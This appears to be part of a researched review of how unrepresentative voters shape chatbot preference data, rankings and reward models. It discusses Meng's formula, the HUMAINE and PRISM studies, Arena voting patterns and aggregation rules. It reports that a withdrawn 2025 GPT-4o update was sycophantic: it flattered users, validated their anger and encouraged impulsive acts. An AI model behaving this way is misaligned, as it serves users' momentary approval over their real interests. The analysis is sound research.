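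The most informative check is to have people judge a sample of pairs without seeing scores, names or posting times, and with the two replies in random order. GuessTheKarma's 400 pairs gave a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. A hundred pairs would give about nine, enough to tell 68% agreement from 90% but not from 75%. The judges should be readers of the same forum. If they come from the general public, low agreement between judges and scores could mean either that the votes were distorted or that the forum's members have different tastes. It also helps to split the judges into two groups and measure how often their majorities agree, because a score is unlikely to predict one group's choices better than the other group does.

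### What arenas avoid

The design of chatbot arenas prevents most of the influence that earlier votes and unequal exposure have on Reddit scores. A visitor compares two answers that nobody else has voted on, so there is no crowd to follow, and the vote doesn't affect how many people see those answers next. The site picks the models and shows both answers together, so they get the same exposure, which Reddit comments almost never get.

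The drawback of this independence is that each comparison usually rests on one person's vote. On Reddit, later voters sometimes correct a careless downvote, but in an arena a careless click becomes the label. Visitors don't have to read both answers to the end, and long answers are tempting to skim. Filtering out hasty votes helps only partly, because time on a page is a rough sign of attention.

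Length and formatting can also sway arena voters, as the Qwen team found when it compared votes from different sources. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this influence, because length and formatting are part of the answers. The blind check also needs to change, since new judges would see the same formatting and might be swayed by it too. A developer could show one group the original answers and another group plain-text versions of similar length. If the winner often changed, presentation would account for many of the votes. Not all of those votes would be mistakes, because a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow.

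## Testing whether voters' preferences differ from other people's

A skewed voter pool misleads only if people who vote tend to have different preferences from people who don't. Suppose only the left-handed members of a cooking forum voted on how much sugar belongs in a cheesecake. Their verdict would probably be close to the whole forum's, because handedness has little to do with a taste for sweetness. If only the members on a diet voted, the verdict could be far off, even if the dieters matched the rest of the forum in age, sex and education.

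### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, turned this condition into a formula:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average preference among voters minus the average in the whole target population. The participation–preference correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the target population between whether a person votes and what that person prefers. It is zero if voting is unrelated to preference.

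The middle term depends on f, the share of the population that votes, and grows as that share shrinks. It is 1 when half the population votes, 3 when a tenth does, and about 10 when one person in a hundred does. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of people's preferences, which measures how much they differ. For a choice between two answers, σ is 0.5 when the population splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees.

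The derivation assigns each person a 1 for voting and a 0 for not voting. The voters' average preference then differs from everyone's average by the covariance between voting and preference, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term. The formula is exact for any dataset because the derivation doesn't depend on how people came to vote. But it assumes that people vote according to their own preferences, so it leaves out the errors that arise when they copy earlier votes.

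In March 2009, about 1.8% of Reddit's visitors voted, which makes the middle term about 7.4. The table shows what would happen if all visitors were evenly split between answers A and B, but those who preferred A were slightly more likely to vote.

| Assumed correlation | Voting rate, people who prefer A | Voting rate, people who prefer B | Voters choosing A | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
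| 0.001 | 1.82% | 1.79% | 50.4% | about 18,000 people |
| 0.005 | 1.87% | 1.74% | 51.8% | about 735 people |
| 0.01 | 1.94% | 1.67% | 53.7% | about 184 people |
| 0.05 | 2.47% | 1.14% | 68.4% | about 7 people |

A correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 4 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 produces an error of about 18 points, which makes a sample of 102,232 voters about as informative as seven people picked at random. All four correlations are assumptions, since nobody has measured one for votes on Reddit. The calculation also counts each voter only once.

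When few people vote, even a small correlation can reflect a large difference in who votes. If 1.8% of people vote on an evenly split question, the maximum correlation is about 0.14, reached when every voter prefers A. The voting rates in the table are easier to judge. At that voting rate, a correlation of 0.05 means that people who prefer A are a little more than twice as likely to vote as people who prefer B. That would be surprising for two cheesecake recipes, but less so for two answers about a politician with a devoted following.

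The last column of the table describes the harm from a lopsided choice of who votes. It differs from the effective number of voters in Mills's data, between 1,200 and 6,500, which describes random error when some people vote far more than others. More votes from the same kind of people don't reduce the harm from a lopsided choice and only shrink the reported margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 102,232 voters, the usual margin would be 0.3 points, so in the third row a researcher would report 53.7%, give or take 0.3, when the truth was 50%.

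### Correlations that researchers have measured

A researcher can't measure the correlation from the votes alone, because everyone in the data voted. The researcher also needs to know what the whole population prefers, which is usually what the votes were collected to estimate.

Elections are an exception. Meng compared a large online survey from 2016 with the actual results and found that people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to appear in the survey and say so. The correlation was about −0.005. If all the polls before that election had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, a correlation of this size would have made them only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A gap in response rates of just a tenth of a percentage point would have produced that correlation.

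*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from India in 2021 with official figures on how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 answers, was too high by 37 percentage points on average, even after weighting. The smaller one, with 2,700 answers, was too high by 14. India has more than 900 million adults, so even for the larger survey, f in Meng's formula was tiny and the middle term was close to 200. A correlation below 0.006 was therefore enough to cause the 37-point error.

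Each question has its own correlation, so 0.005 can't be treated as a typical value or used to conclude that Reddit's votes are usually off by about two points. The same voters might represent other readers well on whether an enzyme loosens fruit and badly on which joke is funniest. The American survey was also designed to match its respondents to the adult population, whereas a forum counts votes from whoever turns up.

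Counting each voter once also makes the data look more reliable than they are, because a pool of votes counts people as often as they voted. For unequal weights, Meng replaces the middle term with √((1 − f + CV²) / f), where CV is the standard deviation of the number of votes per voter, divided by the mean. The range of effective numbers for Mills's data implies that this term was four to nine times as large as the original term. The correlation also changes, because it is now between a person's preference and the number of votes they cast. If the correlation stayed the same, the error would also be four to nine times as large.

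### Differences between age groups

A demographic skew distorts a result only when the group that votes more also has different preferences. Suppose a population is half younger and half older people, and the younger people are twice as likely to vote. If 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer answer A, the population is evenly split, but A gets 51.7% of the votes. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the population is still evenly split, but A gets 56.7%. Knowing that young people are over-represented on Reddit is therefore little help in estimating the error until somebody measures how far their preferences differ from other people's.

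*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured such differences for chatbots in a project called HUMAINE. The project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. They came from 22 groups defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities.

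Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each model a general strength plus adjustments for the judge's age group, ethnicity and politics. They then compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank.

| Groups compared | Average shift in rank, out of 28 places |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 |
| Politics | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 |

The rank of Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, changed with age much more than average. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. If young people cast most of the votes, a leaderboard could rank it first even though older users prefer several other models.

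Some of this movement must be noise. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a few votes can swap two models that are nearly equal. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 per group. A win rate based on 150 comparisons has a margin of error of about eight points, which could span several ranks in the middle of the table. The statistical model reduces this noise by combining data across groups but can't remove it.

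The comparison between the three rows is more convincing than the size of any one shift. The groups for ethnicity and politics were about as large as those for age, so noise should have affected them about as much, but their shifts were only about half as big. This makes it hard to attribute the whole age effect to chance. However, the statistical model pulls small differences towards zero, and may have done so more strongly for ethnicity and politics.

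The noise gets worse when researchers compare two models at a time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE's votes to study disagreement between ethnic and political groups, keeping only 15 models so that each group has enough comparisons. Even so, the smallest ethnic group supplied 1,392 votes for 105 possible pairs, or about 13 per pair. If 60% of people in every group preferred model A to model B, a majority of 13 voters would still favour B about 23% of the time, and their group would wrongly appear to have different preferences.

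People in HUMAINE also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, part of the age effect would reflect which models are good at those subjects. That would weaken the evidence that older and younger people judge the same answers differently, though it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model will please older users.

Despite this disagreement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led overall. After Petrova and colleagues adjusted the results to census figures, it had a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it came first among the older groups in both countries. It also ranks first in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, which used Arena votes to estimate how much the average user would like ten models. Arena's volunteers and a paid, demographically balanced sample therefore seem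 to agree on the best model, even though they differ in who they are, what they ask and why they take part. This is encouraging, but the agreement covers only first place, and all these models have since been superseded.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants, and their paper presents Arena's self-selected voters as a flaw that balanced recruitment corrects. They have published their data, so others can check the ranking. Prolific's participants are also self-selected, because they signed up for paid online studies. A 70-year-old who signs up is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, which could make the measured age gap smaller than the real one.

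### Letting different people pick the winner

HUMAINE shows that rankings differ between groups, but not how much people lose when one group's ranking is applied to everyone. An older study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), examined that loss directly. At the end of 2023, it recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, each participant saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment is still the clearest of its kind.

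The team used its American and British participants, whom it had recruited to match each country's census. Many times over, it drew a small group at random, took the model with the highest average rating as the group's choice, and worked out how well that model suited other people. Some groups were samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole population. Others were 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

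Smaller groups more often chose a model that other people rated poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100 did. All-white groups made choices that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those of mixed groups, but suited people who weren't white less well. A developer who checks only the average would therefore count the all-white group as a success and miss the worse result for the minority.

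Part of the variation came from having only 100 judges. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the full dataset, any of about ten models had a fair chance of ranking first. Some of the regional differences may also be due to chance, although they were large. One model from Meta fell seven places among people in Asia, and one from Mistral rose seven among people in Africa.

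Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than in the arena, while some small open models did much better. Other differences between the two settings could have contributed to these gaps, so they aren't direct evidence that arena voters have unusual tastes. PRISM encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, whereas Arena received many programming questions. PRISM also instructed every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, which removed most of the advantage of long, heavily formatted answers. Participants also disliked refusals, which controversial questions are more likely to provoke.

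The researchers looked for nearly identical questions from different participants, to separate the effect of who was rating from the effect of the topic. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Ratings still varied from person to person when the question was the same, so differences in what people ask probably don't explain all the disagreement. Fourteen people are too few to show whether religion was the reason.

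### Tastes in style and in accuracy

Demographic groups are a crude way to look for differences in taste, since two people of the same age can want very different answers. Caoui instead used Arena's votes to estimate how much people vary in what they value. He assumed that each person gives some weight to features such as length, tone and tables, then used a computer to adjust the average weights, and how much they vary between people, until the predicted votes fit the real ones.

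Caoui found that people differed mainly in their preferences for style, meaning an answer's length, readability, formatting and tone. They agreed much more in preferring models with good benchmark scores. High scores on tests of knowledge made a model more popular for every kind of prompt. High scores on coding tests were associated with more popular answers in coding and mathematics, but less popular ones in writing and casual conversation.

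*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reaches a less reassuring conclusion about accuracy from the same two releases of votes. It used an AI judge to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. With style held constant, accuracy affected votes more than anything else, but mostly because voters rejected inaccurate answers. An average voter would choose an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but one scoring 10 over one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight.

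The two findings are compatible, because Caoui measured a model's general ability, while the later study measured the accuracy of individual answers. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. The rest is variation among answers from the same model, which benchmark scores can't capture. Some of the 16% may also be an artefact of the AI judge, which often disagreed with a second judge about answers of middling accuracy. A voter who seems indifferent to accuracy may have judged it more correctly than the AI did.

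Users were more evenly divided on style. The average voter slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% of users preferred one without. About 46% disliked emoji, while only 9% preferred shorter answers. If each user had to pick one of ten models for everything, the best choice for 53% of them would differ from the best choice for the average user.

These estimates share a weakness. The later release of votes doesn't link a person's visits, and the second study treats every vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who wants a table when comparing washing machines but not in a letter of condolence could therefore look like two people with opposite tastes. Both studies account only roughly for differences between prompts.

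Even so, the estimates suggest which results a skewed pool of voters could overturn. If 58% of voters like tables, the wider public could be evenly split as long as people who like tables are about 1.4 times as likely to vote as people who don't. A site that attracts engineers could plausibly have a gap of that size. By contrast, 84% of voters give accuracy at least some weight. For half the public to be indifferent to accuracy, people who care about it would have to be more than five times as likely to vote as people who don't. Votes from an unrepresentative group are therefore a better guide to whether people want correct answers than to whether they want tables.

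A further skew can arise even when everyone visits the site equally often. The second study notes that people may be more likely to vote when an answer suits their taste. Someone who dislikes long answers might see two of them and leave without voting, so the data would omit their opinion. Caoui adds that Arena's visitors may notice subtle differences in quality or formatting that other people would miss. Their tastes could then be the same as everyone else's but stronger, which would exaggerate the winner's lead without changing who wins.

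Arena voters and Anthropic's paid crowdworkers both prefer agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used three AI models to grade about 14,000 pairs of answers from the two groups' preference data. The share of answers in which the models labeled agreement inappropriate ranged from 31% to 42%, but all three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable than the rejected ones in both groups' data. Replacing arena voters with paid crowdworkers would therefore probably not remove this preference from the data.

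### Heavy voters and newcomers

Most people who don't vote on Arena leave no record, so the closest substitute for them is people who have voted only a few times. Researchers can compare these people with frequent voters by using the voter identifiers in the public log, though the identifiers are imperfect. According to Chen and colleagues, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes in their study, so a small group's habits could affect the totals.

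Among votes cast in the same month on the same pair of unchanged models, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to click "both are bad" than people with fewer votes. Voters clicked it about 17% of the time overall, so frequent voters' choices somewhat overstate how dissatisfied a typical visitor is.

Experience on the site explains only part of why voters grew stricter. Across all voters, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.71 points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among identifiers that Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, so the same people were changing their standards. When they compared an identifier's votes on the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Without the most active 1%, the overall rise was only slightly smaller, at 1.65 points a month.

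Newcomers were becoming stricter as well. The chance that a person's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. They must have picked up their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better chatbots. On these figures, regulars were about as strict as newcomers who arrived two months later. Heavy users may therefore show what other people will expect a little later, which would make them useful to a company planning its next model. The study can't confirm this for people who never visit Arena.

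As rejections rose in 2024, however, people who chose an answer still picked the stronger model about as often as before. A ranking based on which answer won may therefore be less sensitive to changes in the mix of heavy and light voters than a count of acceptable answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether regulars and newcomers pick different winners, the question that matters most to a developer training on preference pairs.

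### When voters know more than other people

Meng's formula counts every difference between voters and the population as an error. That makes sense when the goal is to learn what people prefer. But readers of a programming forum want to know which answer works, and an unrepresentative group of voters may judge that better than a representative one.

Suppose that 10% of a forum's readers can recognise the correct fix for a bug, while the other 90% would guess between two answers. If everyone voted, the correct answer would get 55% of the vote. If the knowledgeable readers were five times as likely to vote as the others, it would get about 68%. That result would be off by 13 points as a measure of all readers' opinions, but it would point to the correct fix much more clearly than if everyone voted.

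Some evidence suggests that votes on technical sites reflect knowledge of the subject. As the Qwen team trained reward models on more Stack Exchange votes, the models got better at spotting factual errors, which would be hard to explain if the voters couldn't tell good answers from bad. For chatbot arenas, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Arena's founders found that its votes agreed with expert judgement.

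Neither result shows that the people who vote most know most. Someone may vote constantly because they are bored, loyal to a programming language or fond of correcting others. In the browser logs from Reddit, frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to open a post before voting on it. A good test would have experts check a sample of answers from a technical forum, then compare how often frequent and occasional voters had backed the right ones. No such comparison seems to be public, and most sites don't release the voting records it would need.

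Studies that compare experts with paid lay raters are easier to find. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of how well messages expressed empathy, on 21 components. Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

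The researchers suggest that lay raters, who lack training in the theories behind the ratings, may have relied on how a message made them feel. That is a shortcoming if the aim is to apply those theories, but less clearly so if the aim is to comfort people, since most people who receive such messages have no training either. An expert might mark a reply down for offering advice too early, even though the recipient was glad to have it. Recipients are better judges of what felt kind, though experts know more about what tends to help over time.

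Expertise can even make voters worse judges of what beginners need. An experienced programmer may upvote a one-line command because it is elegant, while a beginner needs the four steps it replaces. The top-voted answer would then be correct but useless to many of the people asking. Similarly, experience helps heavy chatbot users cope with answers that would confuse a newcomer, however many of the conversations they account for.

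How far to trust knowledgeable voters therefore depends on what they are judging. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities on a scale of 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the whole scale. Expertise can settle some disputes about facts, but not how much a chatbot should defer to a user's religion, so on questions like that, voters' knowledge can't make up for a skewed voter pool.

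A single vote mixes all these judgements. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 decisive votes from the French arena, stresses that such rankings measure preference and don't directly measure factual accuracy. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when asked to name an overall winner. In many conversations, then, people had a favourite without seeing any difference in how trustworthy the two models were. If they had cast one vote each, as arena visitors do, the data would have shown which model they preferred but not that trust had played no part in the choice.

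## Whose preferences prevail when votes are pooled

Developers have to combine votes into one reward model or ranking even when voters disagree. The standard methods weight every vote equally, so people who vote more often have more influence. Giving everyone the same number of votes would remove that advantage, but different counting rules could still produce different winners from the same ballots.

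### How influence grows with the number of votes

Training a reward model means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the labels. For N preference pairs, the standard loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(winner beats loser)

where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the strengths that the model currently gives the two answers. A pair adds little to the loss if the model gave the winner a high chance of winning, and a lot if it didn't. Every pair has the same weight, 1/N. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the voter's identity "hidden context", because it affects the choice but the model never receives it.

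Sorting the same pairs by voter shows how much each person counts. If person i supplied nᵢ pairs, and Lᵢ is the average loss on those pairs, then

loss = Σ (nᵢ / N) × Lᵢ

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, someone who cast 100 votes has a weight of 1%. This follows from averaging over pairs, whether or not developers intend it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a loss that averages over each person's pairs first, which it calls "one person, one voice".

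People who cast many votes change the pooled result only if their choices are unusual. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated its averages twice, first weighting every pair equally and then every annotator equally. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category, so annotators who judged many pairs hardly affected the results. The difference could be larger on a site where a few accounts cast thousands of votes each.

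An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Group A makes up 30% of a population, and 80% of its members prefer answer X to answer Y. Group B makes up the other 70%, and 30% of its members prefer X. So 45% of the population prefers X (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3). The strength gap in the table is X's strength minus Y's on the logarithmic scale.

| Who votes | Group A's share of votes | Votes for X | Strength gap |
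|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| Members of A 3.5 times as often | 60% | 60% | +0.41 |

The reward model now scores X above Y, although nobody has changed their mind. A much smaller difference than 3.5-fold would be enough. X overtakes Y once group A casts more than 40% of the votes, which happens when its members vote about 1.6 times as often as group B's.

Further training can turn a modest lead for one answer into near-unanimity. Under a standard formula given in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), training a chatbot on a reward model multiplies its odds of giving X rather than Y by e^(β × gap), where the gap is X's score minus Y's and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1, a chatbot that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up giving X 45%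 of the time if everyone voted equally, and 60% of the time if group A dominated. With β = 10, the figures would be 12% and 98%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves a more extreme version. In its example, several groups of almost equal size each have a different favourite answer and are indifferent among the rest. The chatbot gives only the largest group's favourite, however small that group's lead. When the groups are this close in size, a slight difference in how often people vote is enough to determine which answer everyone gets.

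### When a score hides the votes

Forum data combines individual votes into a total before training begins. The dataset has one label per pair of comments, whether three people voted or three thousand. A single vote can decide that label in a thread with few votes, but not where one comment leads by 500 points.

Majority labels also make voters look more united than they are. Suppose that group A casts 60% of the votes in every thread, each voter backs one of two comments, and one comment always resembles answer X while the other resembles Y. In an arena, where each vote becomes a label, 60% of the labels would favour X. On a forum, the share would depend on how many people voted in each thread:

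| Voters per pair | Labels favouring X | Strength gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

Voters are evenly split in all three rows, but a model trained on the busiest threads would learn that X is far better. The figures are only illustrative, because Reddit users can upvote both comments and they influence one another.

If an arena's records identify voters reliably, a developer can count each person's votes and reweight them before training. A developer can't do this with a forum score, because only the site's operators know who voted.

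### Why equal votes would not settle the matter

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even if everyone has the same weight, a reward model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any strength, and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random.

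Suppose that 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority of 55% prefers A to both B and C, but B gets the highest score. Nobody ranks B last, whereas the other 45% of people rank A last. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths imply that B would beat A about 63% of the time, although only 45% of people prefer B to A.

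Someone choosing a single default answer for everyone could reasonably prefer B, since it is everybody's first or second choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as tending to favour consensus and to give too little weight to what a majority intensely wants. People who believe the majority should decide can also object that B wins only because C is included, even though C is nobody's first choice. Without C, A would win 55% to 45%.

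A developer can therefore affect the winner by choosing what else to compare. The winner also depends on how often each pair is compared. If an arena compared A with B and A with C equally often but never compared B with C, A would have the highest fitted strength.

The rule also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would lead with 1.10. This would be hard to organise in an arena that hides the models' names, though someone who recognised a model's style could try. Frequent voters would have the most to gain because they supply more of the comparisons.

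### Maximal lotteries

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* starts from the maximal lottery, a rule that would pick A. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that an option drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time against any rival. If one option beats each of the others head to head, as A does, the lottery gives it 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each gets a third. Adding a copy of an existing option splits that option's probability, so a company can't gain by entering several versions of the same model.

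The rule does not correct for unequal participation, because it calculates its margins from the pooled votes. In the example with two groups, the lottery would always choose Y if everyone voted equally often, and always X if group A cast 60% of the votes.

The paper therefore proposes a "robust lottery", a method that calculates the margins separately for each group and then chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result as the mix of groups varies. A setting from 0 to 1 limits how far the mix can differ from the one in the data. At 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At 1, the mix could consist entirely of any one group, so a group gains no weight by casting more votes.

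At this setting, the robust lottery gives X a 60% probability and Y 40%, regardless of how many people are in groups A and B or how often they vote. An answer drawn from the lottery would win 38% of contests against either group's favourite within that group, and changing the probabilities would lower that figure in one of the groups. X gets the larger probability because group A is more united, even though 55% of the population prefers Y. This protects minorities, but most people would not consider it equal representation.

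The paper tested both rules on 37,109 Arena votes from 2025, grouped by the language of the prompt. 71% of the votes were for English prompts, and the rest were for Polish, Russian and Chinese ones. The ordinary lottery assigned all the probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At its most cautious setting, the robust lottery divided the probability among four models and had a higher win rate in its worst language group. On held-out test votes, win rates fell slightly in the groups that had been doing best.

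To measure disagreement, the paper calculates how often two randomly drawn votes on a pair of models come from language groups whose majorities chose different winners. For the five most disputed pairs, the figure was between 42% and 47%, which is high because it can't exceed 50% when the groups fall into two camps. But the measure doesn't account for the size of the majorities, so two groups that split 51–49 in opposite directions count as much as two that split 90–10.

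Some of those majorities also rest on very few votes. In the most disputed pair, English-language voters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Flash. This pair had 54 English, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese comparisons. As with the small groups in HUMAINE, five votes could easily show the wrong majority by chance. The paper also picked these five pairs because they were the most extreme of 253, so chance probably exaggerated their disagreement. The results are a good reason to collect more votes in other languages, but they are weak evidence about any particular pair.

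### How few votes can change the leader

Every vote has the same weight in the Bradley–Terry calculation, but surprising votes move the models' estimated strengths further. A vote's pull on the estimates is one minus the probability the formula gave that result. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win has a pull of 0.05 and a loss has a pull of 0.95, nineteen times as much.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this property to test how fragile leaderboards are. For each pair of closely ranked models, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between them, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the whole ranking. The method can miss a small set of votes that would reverse the order, but the recalculation confirms every reversal the method finds.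 The table shows how many results they had to remove to change first place.

| Data | Results in the data | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

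The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, and removing two votes moved the runner-up into first place. In those votes, the runner-up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The voters may have had good reasons, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

This fragility arises wherever the leaders are nearly tied, and the basketball results show that it doesn't require careless or unusual voters. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was less fragile because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compared only six models, which leaves fewer chances for a near-tie at the top.

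The experiment shows that a person can affect a close race without voting thousands of times. In Caoui's data from summer 2024, the average Arena voter cast 2.1 votes, so one ordinary visitor could have cast both votes that decided first place here. But those two votes were found by searching for the most damaging ones, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The experiment also doesn't measure participation skew, because the analysis left out who cast the votes.

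A larger group of indifferent voters can distort a ranking more broadly. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five ranks. To test whether frequent voters determine a ranking, someone would have to remove or reduce their votes and recalculate it, which requires reliable voter identifiers.

### Thumbs-up votes and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

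The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in training is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

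The case shows that adding users' clicks to the training of a carefully trained model can make it worse by the company's own standards, but not that the people who clicked were unrepresentative. OpenAI didn't say how many users clicked, who they were, or how it converted their clicks into rewards. Because it changed several things at once, it couldn't say how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

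Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and their thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Patterns of use include people who never click a thumb, so wider participation might not have prevented the mistake. Most people may enjoy flattery at the time, even if it serves them badly later. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did think that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the favourable response from the larger group of ordinary users.

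### Whose opinions reward models favour

Researchers can also audit a finished reward model by checking whose opinions it scores highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The models scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population answering the survey. Elle then compared these percentages with the real answers of 60 groups to find which groups each model resembled most.

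The models differed greatly in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. The average correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. On average, the models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

This is nearly the opposite of what Reddit's American user base would suggest, since it leans towards college graduates. But Elle didn't examine who had supplied the training labels, and the seven models didn't learn from one common pool of Reddit votes. The finding about education is also among the less certain ones, because the models' rankings of education groups correlated at only 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups.

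The method may explain part of the result. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will give them all similar percentages, so it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

Even a perfect audit would need a further comparison to trace a reward model's opinions to its voters, because developers build reward models from language models that already have leanings. Christian and colleagues asked ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships.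 Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" first and the other "Love".

The team then trained its own reward models, changing only the underlying language model and the amount or source of the preference data. The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start and narrowed with training, but about 77,000 preference pairs didn't close it. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. The experiment covered mainly one contrast in values, so reducing other leanings might take more or less data.

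Voters' tastes may therefore matter least in small datasets, where the original language model still has the most influence. A developer who trains on 10,000 pairs from a specialist forum could wrongly blame or credit the forum's members for opinions the model had before training. With several hundred thousand pairs, who voted probably matters more. To separate the two influences, an auditor could collect votes from two different groups and train separate copies of two language models on each set.

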